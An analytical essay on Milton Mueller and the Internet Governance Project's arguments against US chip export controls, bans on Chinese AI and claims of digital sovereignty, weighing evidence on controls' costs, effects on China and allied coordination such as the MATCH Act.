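# Milton Mueller and the Internet Governance Project on AI geopolitics, chip export controls and digital sovereignty

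## Mueller, the Internet Governance Project and the premises of their argument

Milton Mueller is an American scholar of communications policy and a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He directs the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research and advocacy group that studies how states, companies and technical bodies control digital technology. Since the late 2010s, Mueller and IGP have opposed a growing number of US restrictions on digital trade imposed in the name of national security, including limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and bans on Chinese apps and AI models. They argue that these restrictions break up a computing system that depends on being global, and that officials have never shown that the restrictions make anyone safer.

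Mueller studied telephone policy before he turned to the internet. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, posts at Rutgers and Syracuse, and books from the 1990s on telephone deregulation and on telecommunications reform in China. Governments in the United States and Europe had spent the 1980s breaking up or privatising telephone monopolies. Mueller told the editor Justin Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that he thought this change was comparable to the transition from feudalism to capitalism.

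The Internet Governance Project (IGP) began in 2004 and moved to Georgia Tech when the university recruited Mueller from Syracuse in 2015. On its *About Us* page, IGP says it prefers open global trade in information technology and internet governance "rooted in nonstate actors", and opposes "censorship, nationalism and jurisdictional fragmentation". It lists the Ford Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and private-sector organisations as funders. The group argues from commitments it held long before the dispute over Chinese AI. Several people write for its blog, and their posts do not always represent Mueller's views.

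### What Mueller took from the fight over ICANN

Mueller's views on government were formed by a dispute over who should control the master list of top-level internet names such as .com. When someone types a web address, the domain name system finds the numerical address of the right computer, which works everywhere only if the whole world uses the same list. Computer scientists kept the list informally until the internet opened to the public and names became valuable. The Clinton administration wanted neither national regulation nor an intergovernmental agency in charge, and in 1998 a private non-profit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the list.

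The US government, however, kept final authority. Mueller wanted it to give up that authority, and he wanted ICANN to answer to internet users through elected board members. He lost on elections. He told Hendrix that the board isolated the critics who won seats and that ICANN then abolished elections. The US did give up control, after other governments attacked it at a telecommunications conference in 2012 and Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance made it harder to defend in 2013. According to Georgia Tech, opponents in Washington spoke of "giving away control of the Internet to Russia and China", and a Texas judge did not reject the last legal challenge until the evening of 30 September 2016. IGP calls itself the earliest and most consistent advocate of the change.

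Mueller concluded that an institution outside the control of any state can run a worldwide technical resource. It is doubtful how far this applies beyond the internet. Everyone who uses the internet gains from a single register, so the parties to the ICANN dispute shared an interest in keeping it working, while states that compete over military technology have much less interest in common. Mueller concedes part of this. He told Hendrix that he expects no solution from nation-states, whether alone or by agreement, and that private institutions do not seem able to impose "hard forms of regulation" either.

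### The digital ecosystem

He carried the same outlook into AI. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, set out his framework as a working paper, and the journal *Telecommunications Policy* published the article in 2025 as *It's just distributed computing*. The framework describes a "digital ecosystem" with four parts:

- **Computing devices** are the machines that process information, from phones to the servers in data centres, together with the chips inside them.
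- **Networks** are the cables, radio links and shared technical rules that let those machines exchange information.
- **Data** is whatever people and machines have put into digital form, such as text, images and records of behaviour.
- **Software** is the set of programs that tell the devices what to do with the data. A trained AI model belongs here by function, though its contents come from data.

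In the published article, Mueller describes AI as "a general functionality of distributed computing", meaning many machines sharing work over a network. He argues that it is not a single technology, because the label covers a great variety of machine-learning applications that share little besides the computing ecosystem. Each application is also subject to its own body of law. Georgia Tech's January 2026 account of his related work gives the examples of copyright law for the scraping of training data and the Food and Drug Administration for AI in medicine.

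His other argument is historical. The working paper describes the idea of machine intelligence as latent in computing from the 1940s and ties each later advance to improvements in all four parts of the ecosystem. In support, three short case studies in the published article show that large-scale machine-learning applications have been in use since the rise of the internet, well before chatbots, and raised the public policy concerns that people now associate with AI. If these disputes came before language models, the models cannot have caused them. Three cases are enough to show that some current worries are old, but a history of this kind is thin evidence for the working paper's broader claim that "every one of the problems" attributed to AI arose earlier. Privacy and copyright fit the pattern well, though software that carries out long tasks with little supervision fits it less obviously.

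A chatbot's reply illustrates the framework. Someone types a question on a phone, and an app packages the text and finds the company's server through the domain name system, which ICANN oversees. Networks carry the request to a data centre, perhaps in another country. Software there splits the text into short pieces called tokens and converts them into numbers. Specialised chips use the model, a very large file of numerical weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The network then carries the reply back to the phone. The process uses data both as the question and, much earlier, as the mass of text from which the developer computed the weights.

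The chatbot could not reply without all four components. Mueller's point is that a web search twenty years ago would have followed nearly the same path. He infers that anyone who tries to govern "AI" as such will end up having to control all four, and he would rather have rules for particular applications. But the four components are not equally general. The chips that train and run large models are a narrow class of product, and very few firms can make them.

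### How AI chips are made, and what the United States restricted in October 2022

An AI chip starts as a design. The American company Nvidia leads in graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and so suit the training of large models. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. The American companies Cadence and Synopsys supply such software, according to Wei and Zhan, two visiting researchers who wrote about US–China "decoupling" for IGP's blog in April 2025.

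Nvidia has no factory for these chips, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a plant that manufactures chips for other firms. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually run by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The foundry coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, etches material away, deposits new layers, and repeats the cycle many times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. Much of the other equipment comes from American and Japanese firms. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers of that memory.

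No country holds the whole chain, which agrees with IGP's picture of a global system. But several stages are chokepoints, held by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access. The United States can act on foreign chokepoints as well as its own through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 against any firm making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

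Washington had mostly targeted named companies until October 2022, when the department restricted access for China as a whole to certain advanced processors and to manufacturing equipment related to advanced computing. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, two GPUs that developers used to train large models. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The department closed that loophole in 2023 by also considering a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Wei and Zhan describe the October 2022 measures more broadly, as a ban that also covered design software and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The Congressional Research Service's chronology is more careful, and places the extension to Chinese design firms that use American software in 2023.

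Mueller argues in his working paper that no clear line separates the governance of AI from the governance of the wider ecosystem. The Commerce Department nevertheless set a threshold based on measured performance, which restricted data-centre processors but not ordinary phones and laptops. Nvidia's quick redesign shows how little may separate a forbidden chip from a permitted one. Such a threshold seems workable for chips well above or below it but arbitrary for those close to it, and officials have to keep moving it.

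### Neo-mercantilism and the reversal of US policy

Mueller calls policy of this kind neo-mercantilism, the use of trade and industry to increase the state's power and security. Adam Smith attacked the older mercantilism of early modern Europe for raising barriers to exchange and enriching the merchants who lobbied for them. The Internet Governance Project's *Why we need to start talking about neo-mercantilism* (2021) defines neo-mercantilism by the fusion of the economy with the state's political and military interests. It treats mercantilism as a pattern of interaction between states, practised by both China and the United States, with the United States perhaps "the more aggressive of the two". In the journal article *Regulation of platform market access by the United States and China* (2021), Mueller and his colleague Karim Farhat applied the term to digital services.

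Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological lead, so it should promote and withhold technology along national lines. This belief often motivates neo-mercantilist policies. Mueller uses "tech nationalists" rather loosely for the American politicians who fought the ICANN transition, and he also sees "tech nationalism" in today's tariffs and in European plans for a home-grown set of digital services.

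In his account, these policies displaced an order built from the 1980s onward. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Asia and digital neo-mercantilism* (2022), he describes how states sold their telephone monopolies, private bodies took over technical standards, and the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 opened trade in digital equipment. Developing economies' share of world exports of the products covered by that agreement rose from 26% in 1996 to 63% in 2015.

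IGP and Mueller date the end of this order differently. IGP's blog post *Diverse Experts challenge national security rationales underlying US digital governance* (2023) says that the United States has "abruptly reversed its liberal policies" since 2016. Mueller told Hendrix that the United States had been "securitizing internet governance" consistently from about 2018. The later date fits the events better. In 2016 Washington was still giving up its hold on ICANN. In 2018 Congress widened the review of foreign investment in high-tech firms, and the Congressional Research Service dates the tightening of chip controls from the same year. IGP's *Cyber Nationalism and Digital Trade* (2018) reports that the group's annual workshop that May already posed a choice between digital free trade and "cyber nationalism". Mueller also points to the campaign against Huawei, the loss of US licences by four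 Chinese telecommunications firms, and the cancellation of several international cables because of Chinese part-ownership. He blames both parties, and thinks the Biden administration may have sped up the process.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, also complained in November 2023 of a "dramatic shift" in US digital trade policy. Because it shares much of IGP's outlook, its agreement is some evidence that the policy changed but weaker evidence that the change was wrong.

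Mueller's claim is about escalation. He describes distrust as "reciprocal and contagious", with each side's barriers justifying the other's, and this can be true whichever side moved first. The word "reversal" can suggest that Washington did, but China adopted a national plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Mueller himself writes that Beijing has always used access to its market to obtain foreign technology, and that since 2020 it has restricted the flow of business data across its borders.

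The label treats economic and security aims as fused, so analysts cannot use it to distinguish a restriction that shelters a domestic industry from one that answers a real security threat. IGP asked experts at its 2023 workshop in Washington how policymakers can make this distinction.

### The premises

Three premises carry the arguments that Mueller and IGP build on this ground.

One premise is that AI is general-purpose computing, which would mean that a restriction aimed at AI spreads to everything else that computes. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), written against OpenAI's request for a ban on Chinese models, predicts that restrictions will spread from apps to home routers, laptops and cars. This prediction depends on governments being unable or unwilling to limit restrictions to a narrow class of goods, which is a claim about politics as much as about technology.

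*Trade in digital technology benefits both sides.* IGP wrote in a 2021 post that shared capital and a division of labour have been "of enormous benefit to both" China and the United States. The Congressional Research Service partly supports this, noting that sales to China before 2018 brought American chip firms revenue but also allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities. A defender of controls can accept both points and treat the second as the reason for controls. The disagreement is over relative gains. Someone who thinks a stronger Chinese chip industry endangers the United States will not be persuaded by proof that both countries grew richer. IGP replies that states cannot easily use firms for strategic ends without ruining the efficiency that makes them valuable, but it asserts this confidently and offers little evidence in that post.

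*National-security claims need evidence.* Mueller told the 2023 workshop that the new idea of a security threat "has no clear definition" and that he saw "no scientific basis" for the cost-benefit analysis behind it. The Internet Governance Project's *What is 'national' security in a globally connected digital economy?* objects that such claims have become "political trump cards" that prevent any examination of trade-offs. In the Project's *Understanding National Security in a Digital Age* (2024), the workshop recommended that Washington stop treating a product's country of origin as the primary sign of risk.

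This is a reasonable demand to make of governments, but it is easier to meet for some threats than for others. IGP wrote in a 2025 post that no major breach of US national security attributed to China has relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That is relevant to an app accused of spying. It has little bearing on chip controls, which aim to slow a military capability that may not exist yet and so has left no incidents to count. Mueller puts the burden of proof on the state that restricts trade, but officials who fear a large and irreversible loss will want to act before there is proof. Mueller and IGP also claim that controls are costly and do not work, and for chips, evidence on both claims has accumulated since October 2022.

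## The case against chip export controls

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) has argued in a series of blog posts that when Washington denies China a chip or a machine, China pays for a domestic substitute. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that controls therefore work against their own purpose. The posts also argue that American firms lose sales that would have paid for research. *Intel's Glorious Past and Current Funeral* (2025) attributes America's lead in chips to winning in a global market, which controls shrink.

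Foreign suppliers can pick up the lost sales, so Washington pushes its allies to adopt the same rules. China retaliates by restricting something it controls, and each round of restrictions gives officials and lobbyists grounds for a wider one. The Internet Governance Project covers the allies in *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023) and the retaliation in *What Will China's New Export Controls Achieve* (2023), and lists both under Karim Farhat. *Running a Race*, which covers how the controls widen, refers to Mueller in the third person, so a colleague may have written that too.

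In autumn 2026 the Internet Governance Project reported "growing skepticism" among experts about whether the controls work. There is some skepticism, for example in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. But Washington's stated aims are more modest. The Congressional Research Service describes them as restricting China's access to advanced chips, slowing its development of competitive capabilities and keeping the United States ahead. Controls could achieve all of these aims and still do more harm than good, or speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

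### Whether the controls slow China

The Internet Governance Project concedes in its *IGP Year in Review 2025* (2025) that the United States "successfully choked off China's access to advanced hardware". Defenders of controls like to cite figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 500 large computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of the clusters' total performance and China about 15%.

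The controls explain only part of this five-to-one lead, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The dataset covers a minority of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. It also counts machines by location, so China's total excludes those that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Running a Race* cites a Reuters report that by March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was working with a cloud firm in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. A Chinese customer can use such chips over a network without any of them entering China.

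The Commerce Department introduced a new rule on 19 November 2026 to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. The chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The burden falls on the firms that sell the chips and run the data centres. In May the department had already said in guidance that a licence might depend on who owned the buyer, according to Sinolytics' *Who controls AI?*. An ownership test does not cover a Malaysian company that buys chips and rents them to a Chinese one, but the November rule depends on who receives the computing power.

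The rule is in force but too new to have visible results. The best indication of what it might do is a forecast by Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI lab. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The rule may not achieve a complete cut-off, but the forecast is still hard to reconcile with the view that chips no longer matter much to Chinese labs. It also supports IGP's complaint that the controls leaked, because for four years they left overseas computing available and a leading lab came to depend on it.

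Chinese labs have learned to do more with each chip. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) is named after a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that turns pages of text into images, so that a language model can take in a long document with fewer tokens. IGP infers from such work that the aim of keeping China from catching up "seems to be slipping away". But DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American labs with more hardware can use them too. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst, told The Cipher Brief in *Export Controls Backfire* that efficiency and raw computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier".

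Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China can make up the difference by combining large numbers of chips and using its other advantages. *Running a Race* adds cheap electricity to these advantages. China has been building data centres in its energy-rich western provinces to serve the east, and its total computing capacity reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Cheap electricity lets an operator run more chips that are less energy-efficient, but those chips still have to be manufactured.

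The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. That gap is small given the large difference in hardware, which suggests that a lead in chips produces only a modest lead in models. Nobody knows how close Chinese labs would be with free access to Nvidia's products, and they also rent computing power and train on the output of American models, which complicates the comparison. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that sales to China of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, help Chinese firms offset their lack of computing power in the short term. This indicates that the shortage is real and that the controls probably slow China, though by months more than years.

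### Whether they make China self-reliant

IGP has stronger evidence on this point. *Running a Race* reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 15% of China's chipmaking equipment before the US controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their share is now about 40% in both etching and thin-film deposition. Since December 2025, Chinese plants seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment domestically.

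The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, answers that China wanted self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2006 national plan that already called for it. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls.

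Both accounts can be right. A subsidy can build a toolmaker, but it cannot easily get chip plants to use inferior machines while better foreign ones are for sale. The threat of a cut-off does get them to switch, which gives the toolmaker customers and practice. Something similar has happened with chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that Chinese firms have bought more domestic chips since 2022–23, partly as a hedge against future restrictions. Although the controls did not create China's policy, they seem to have generated demand for domestic suppliers that subsidies alone had not.

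The trend is clearest in older, cheaper types of chip, where China now has about half of the world's capacity. These chips run cars and appliances but are not used to train large models, so China's output of them is weak evidence of how soon it could replace Nvidia. China also still depends heavily on foreign tools. By IGP's own account, China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level ten years earlier.

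Huang would rather keep China as a customer, arguing that selling there makes China dependent on American technology, which serves American interests. In October 2025 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, attacked this view. The Internet Governance Project summarises him as warning that deeper economic dependence on China would "only finance America's own destruction". In *Why the China Doves Are Wrong*, Sankar argues that the Chinese Communist Party believes that for China to rise "the U.S. must fall". Each man's company has money at stake, Nvidia in Chinese sales and Palantir in American defence contracts.

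Events since then have not clearly favoured either view. Beijing told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, and IGP treats this as the outcome Huang predicted. It also follows from Sankar's view, because a government bent on independence will refuse to depend on American suppliers whatever Washington offers. If Beijing has made up its mind, lifting the controls will not restore China's dependence on American chips. In that case, IGP's argument is a better reason to regret imposing the controls in 2022 than to repeal them now.

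### What American firms and consumers lose

Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory in spring 2025 after Washington began to require licences for chips the company had designed for China (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). By October, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). Beijing's own ban accounts for some of that fall. In January 2026, after Huang gave that figure, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales to China and began to review them case by case. The change came with a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips (JD Supra, *A Mixed Bag of Chips*).

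For the wider industry, *Running a Race* cites economists at the Federal Reserve, who estimated that export controls since 2010 had cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value and Chinese targets $18 billion. The American companies' revenue fell by 8.9% on average and their employment by 7.3%. IGP concludes that controls hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. The estimate is poor evidence about which side lost more, because only listed companies have a market value and Huawei, perhaps the most important target, is not listed. It also covers all kinds of controls over more than a decade. It is still decent evidence that controls cost American suppliers money.

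Export controls have done lasting damage to American industry before. *H200*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes how American satellite makers lost market share after Washington restricted their exports, because Europe subsidised its own component makers to replace them. American software firms were losing ground to foreign ones until the United States dropped its limits on encryption in 1999. In both cases foreign rivals could make a good substitute fairly soon, but so far they cannot do so for the most advanced AI chips.

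IGP's *Intel* post calls American semiconductor policy a failure on all three of its pillars: subsidies for domestic factories, export controls and decoupling from China. Its main evidence is Intel, whose share price fell from $62 in 2021 to about $18 despite the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave $55 billion to chip companies. But IGP itself blames Intel's decline on a failure to adapt and on its attempt to both design and manufacture its chips. Intel's decline may count against the subsidies, but it is almost no evidence about export controls.

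The case against export controls also extends to consumers, through the price of memory chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026), a post listed under Mueller's name, reports that the price of ordinary memory has risen by roughly 700% since 2022. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which take about 90% of the revenue, have moved production to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. It earns margins of 70% or more, compared with 20–30% for ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory took up 2% of the three firms' silicon wafers in 2023, and IGP expects it to take up 20% by the end of 2026. Phones have become more expensive as a result, and in India sales of models under $100 fell by 59% in a year.

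The post acknowledges that AI demand contributes to the memory shortage but calls US policy the "real culprit". ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese firm that makes ordinary memory, is expanding fast. In January 2025 the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Private American firms may still buy from it, but they fear losing federal contracts, or a later and stricter listing that would suddenly cut off their supply. The post argues that if Apple could sign a large contract with CXMT without that risk, the Western shortage would collapse "almost overnight".

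This goes too far. CXMT already sells its memory, and when phone makers in China use it, more of Samsung's is left for everyone else. Apple's order would mostly change who gets which chips. Increasing supply requires more factories, which the *Intel* post says take ten years to build. The restrictions that hold back supply are those on the machines CXMT would need to expand. They make a better argument than the one about Apple, though their effect on supply is slower.

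The memory shortage also weakens IGP's argument about lost revenue. When makers cannot keep up with demand for AI hardware, Nvidia can probably sell a chip in Texas if it is barred from selling it in Shanghai. Losing the Chinese market hurts American research budgets much less in a boom than it would in a slump.

### Allies and the MATCH Act

A control on chipmaking machines works only if every maker observes it. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies' *Tech War 2.0* (2025), the Dutch government has since 2019 withheld the licence ASML needs to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 the government also began to require licences for certain older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength makes fine patterns harder to print. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor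 manufacturing equipment* (2023) quotes the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, as saying that the step was taken "on national security grounds".

In its post on the Dutch measures, IGP objects that officials cited no evidence for their claims of Chinese espionage, and that it was unknown whether anyone had analysed the economic trade-offs. It also calls the policy inconsistent because most military equipment uses mature chips. Missiles and radios do use mature chips, but this argument does not address the concern about AI, which needs advanced chips.

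The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would restrict exports of certain chipmaking equipment and components. As introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban the export of DUV lithography systems to anyone in China and name five Chinese chip firms as restricted buyers. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule for goods made abroad with American technology. The Act would bind American exporters directly and could reach foreign ones even without their governments' agreement. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon among the main targets.

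The bill has support in both parties. AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The latest step it lists is approval by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026) that Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill in early December.

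Both IGP and the Act's defenders cite the fall in the American share of China's equipment imports from 23% to 9% in ten years, while Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore sold more. IGP takes this as a sign that controls backfire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that uneven controls bring the "worst of both worlds", in which China still gets its tools and American firms lose the sale. The think tank adds that when allies adopt controls late, China stockpiles in the meantime. This is a sound argument for common rules if one accepts the aim of the controls. The Institute for Progress, another think tank that backs the bill, told Manufacturing Dive that controls on toolmaking had been "critical" to the American lead in AI computing.

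IGP attributes Congress's enthusiasm to lobbying. It cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, is a driving force behind the bill, which would make it harder for CXMT to equip new factories. Micron stands to gain from the bill, and IGP admits that Nvidia stands to gain from the opposite policy, but neither company's interest settles whether the policy is wise. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that a statute would make the controls on equipment almost impossible to change. This is a more practical worry, because officials have to keep adjusting such rules.

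The controls have mostly widened, as IGP's account predicts. In December 2024 the department extended its country-wide limits to high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, and added 136 Chinese companies to its blacklist. But the easing of January 2026 went the other way.

### Chinese retaliation

China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in August 2023. It had produced 98% of the world's gallium the year before. In the post, Farhat nevertheless expected the measure to hurt industrial supply chains without choking them, since other countries could raise production or find substitutes. Farhat judged that "China may lose more". The United States used only 18 tonnes of gallium in 2022, little enough to stockpile.

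That forecast now looks too optimistic. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About How the U.S. Chip Controls* (2024) reports that China answered the December 2024 controls with an export ban of its own. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on lithium batteries and on products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* identifies consequences for commercial supply chains and for the defence industry, which the chip controls were supposed to help. Replacing Chinese materials is also slow. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China "Decoupling" in AI* (2025), by Wei and Zhan, reports that Albemarle, the world's largest lithium producer, paused a planned American refinery because of market uncertainty.

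It is harder to say how much of this the chip controls caused. Farhat recalls that China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010 over a detained fishing captain, long before any dispute about AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that China has strengthened its export controls since 2020 and used them to retaliate and to coerce. Beijing would probably have used minerals as a weapon in some dispute even without the chip controls. Still, the timing of China's 2023 and 2024 measures ties them closely to chips, and a fair account of the chip controls has to include those measures among the drawbacks.

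Sankar takes the October 2025 measures as proof that the United States must stop depending on China, while IGP sees such retaliation as a reason to stop provoking China. A government could follow both lessons by reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals before restricting chip exports, but Washington restricted chip exports first.

### Whether the controls are worth their cost

The case against export controls depends largely on how much it matters to delay China by some months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if AI is about to accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, the first country to get there will have something others cannot quickly imitate, so a short delay could be decisive. If progress levels off, it argues, China catches up a little later and the United States has given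 up a market.

IGP rejects the first possibility. *Running a Race* says that Mueller and others have "debunked the whole theory" of superintelligence, and that AI has no finish line, only incremental gains. It relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power comes more from using a technology across the economy than from inventing it first. Ding's argument is serious, and if he is right, a delay of months matters little. But the progress of 2026 is hard to describe as incremental, and a policy of this size should not depend on certainty that superintelligence is impossible. The delay has considerable value even if officials think superintelligence is only fairly likely.

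IGP also doubts the military benefit of export controls. It points to the war in Iran, where American superiority in chips, aircraft and intelligence did not dislodge the regime or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. It finds it hard to imagine that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war with China. The Iranian case shows that better technology is not always enough to win, but a country could still be worse off without it, especially against an opponent of similar strength.

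The benefits of the controls also come sooner than the harms. Delaying China helps now, but Chinese self-reliance, once achieved, would permanently end the leverage that the controls provide. The International Center for Law & Economics declines to recommend a policy in its issue brief on this choice, because it finds that the best policy depends on forecasts of AI and of China's progress in chips. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive can reasonably accept faster growth in China's chip industry in exchange for the delay, but someone who expects a competition lasting decades should be much more reluctant, and should ask for an estimate of how much the controls speed up that growth before Washington widens them again. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* urges Washington to improve its capacity for this kind of analysis, which is close to what Mueller has asked for since 2023.

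## The case against bans on Chinese AI and claims to digital sovereignty

Besides chip controls, which limit what American companies may sell, Mueller and the Internet Governance Project (IGP) oppose limits on what people may buy and use, such as American bans on Chinese apps, AI models and routers. They are equally opposed to digital sovereignty, the claim that a state should have authority over the data, networks and digital services used in its territory. Their opposition to bans and to digital sovereignty rests on a theory of the internet that Mueller had worked out by 2020.

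### Sovereignty and the shared network

After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, some governments called for national internets, and critics warned that the internet would fragment. In *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017), Mueller argued that "fragment" was the wrong word. The internet is one network because every machine on it uses the Internet Protocol, a common set of rules for addressing and forwarding data. Mueller explained in *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace* (2020) that it would fragment only if the world split between incompatible protocols, and that was not happening. States were trying to make authority over networks match their borders, which he calls alignment, by pressuring the internet providers and platforms within their reach.

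In *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (*International Studies Review*, 2019), Mueller argued that territorial sovereignty, by which he means supreme and exclusive authority over a territory, does not suit cyberspace. Each cable and server is in some state's territory, but the connected machines also form a virtual space that belongs to no state. Its protocols are open to everyone, tens of thousands of independent operators run its networks, and non-governmental bodies assign its names and addresses. A state can seize a server, but it cannot control everything the machines do together. Mueller therefore compares cyberspace to the high seas, a commons that no state owns.

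He calls the result a "jurisdictional paradox" because a state cannot have both sovereignty and a globally connected internet. It can cut itself off and rule a "digital island", which is not viable for any large economy, or it can try to impose its rules on everyone, which only one state can succeed in doing. His example of the second course is European data-protection law, which applies to companies wherever they are based. Most American multinationals chose to comply, and ICANN had to change how it handled registration records, so the law became close to a global standard.

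Much of this follows from defining sovereignty as exclusive authority. No connected state has exclusive authority over its part of the internet, but no trading state has exclusive authority over its economy either, and people still call such states sovereign. Johannes Thumfart made a similar objection in *The liberal internet in the postliberal era* (2024), asking how "clear-cut and absolute" Mueller imagined a state's monopoly on violence to be. For Thumfart, states construct sovereignty by recognising one another. Mueller replied in the Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024) that governments recognise Russia or Iran because those states control force in their territory. He is probably right, but such control has always come in degrees, and a state content with partial control can avoid the paradox.

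Hill, a former senior official at the International Telecommunication Union, also noted in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, a review of Mueller's 2017 book, that courts already apply national law to what people do online and that online criminals go to ordinary prisons. He asked what would stop dominant companies from abusing their power if states withdrew. In his reading, Mueller relies on competition to do this, while internet markets are becoming more concentrated.

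China is the hardest case for the theory. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes how Beijing offered American technology companies access to its market, absorbed what they knew and built a system of surveillance and censorship on the internet. China blocks much of the foreign web and is still one of the world's great trading powers. In his Hague speech, Mueller called any attempt at sovereignty over cyberspace "doomed to fail". In his reply to Thumfart, he made the more defensible claim that states can put it into practice, but with ruinous consequences. China's record suggests that a government can get most of the control it wants and stay connected enough to prosper, though its citizens lose freedom as a result.

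Mueller had mostly offered a critique, but his *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) adds an alternative. The Internet Governance Project's *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025) summarises its argument that ICANN has kept the internet's registries out of geopolitical struggles, which makes governance by non-state actors look "viable and preferable" for digital technology more widely. But ICANN is a Californian company, as Hill pointed out, and American courts have authority over it, so it is not as far outside state control as this implies. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, shares Mueller's worry that international law does not prevent states from splitting the internet into national networks. But he looks for the remedy within international law, which also recognises authority that isn't based on territory. That seems a more realistic starting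 point for AI, since no private body in that field has a position like ICANN's.

### OpenAI's filing against DeepSeek

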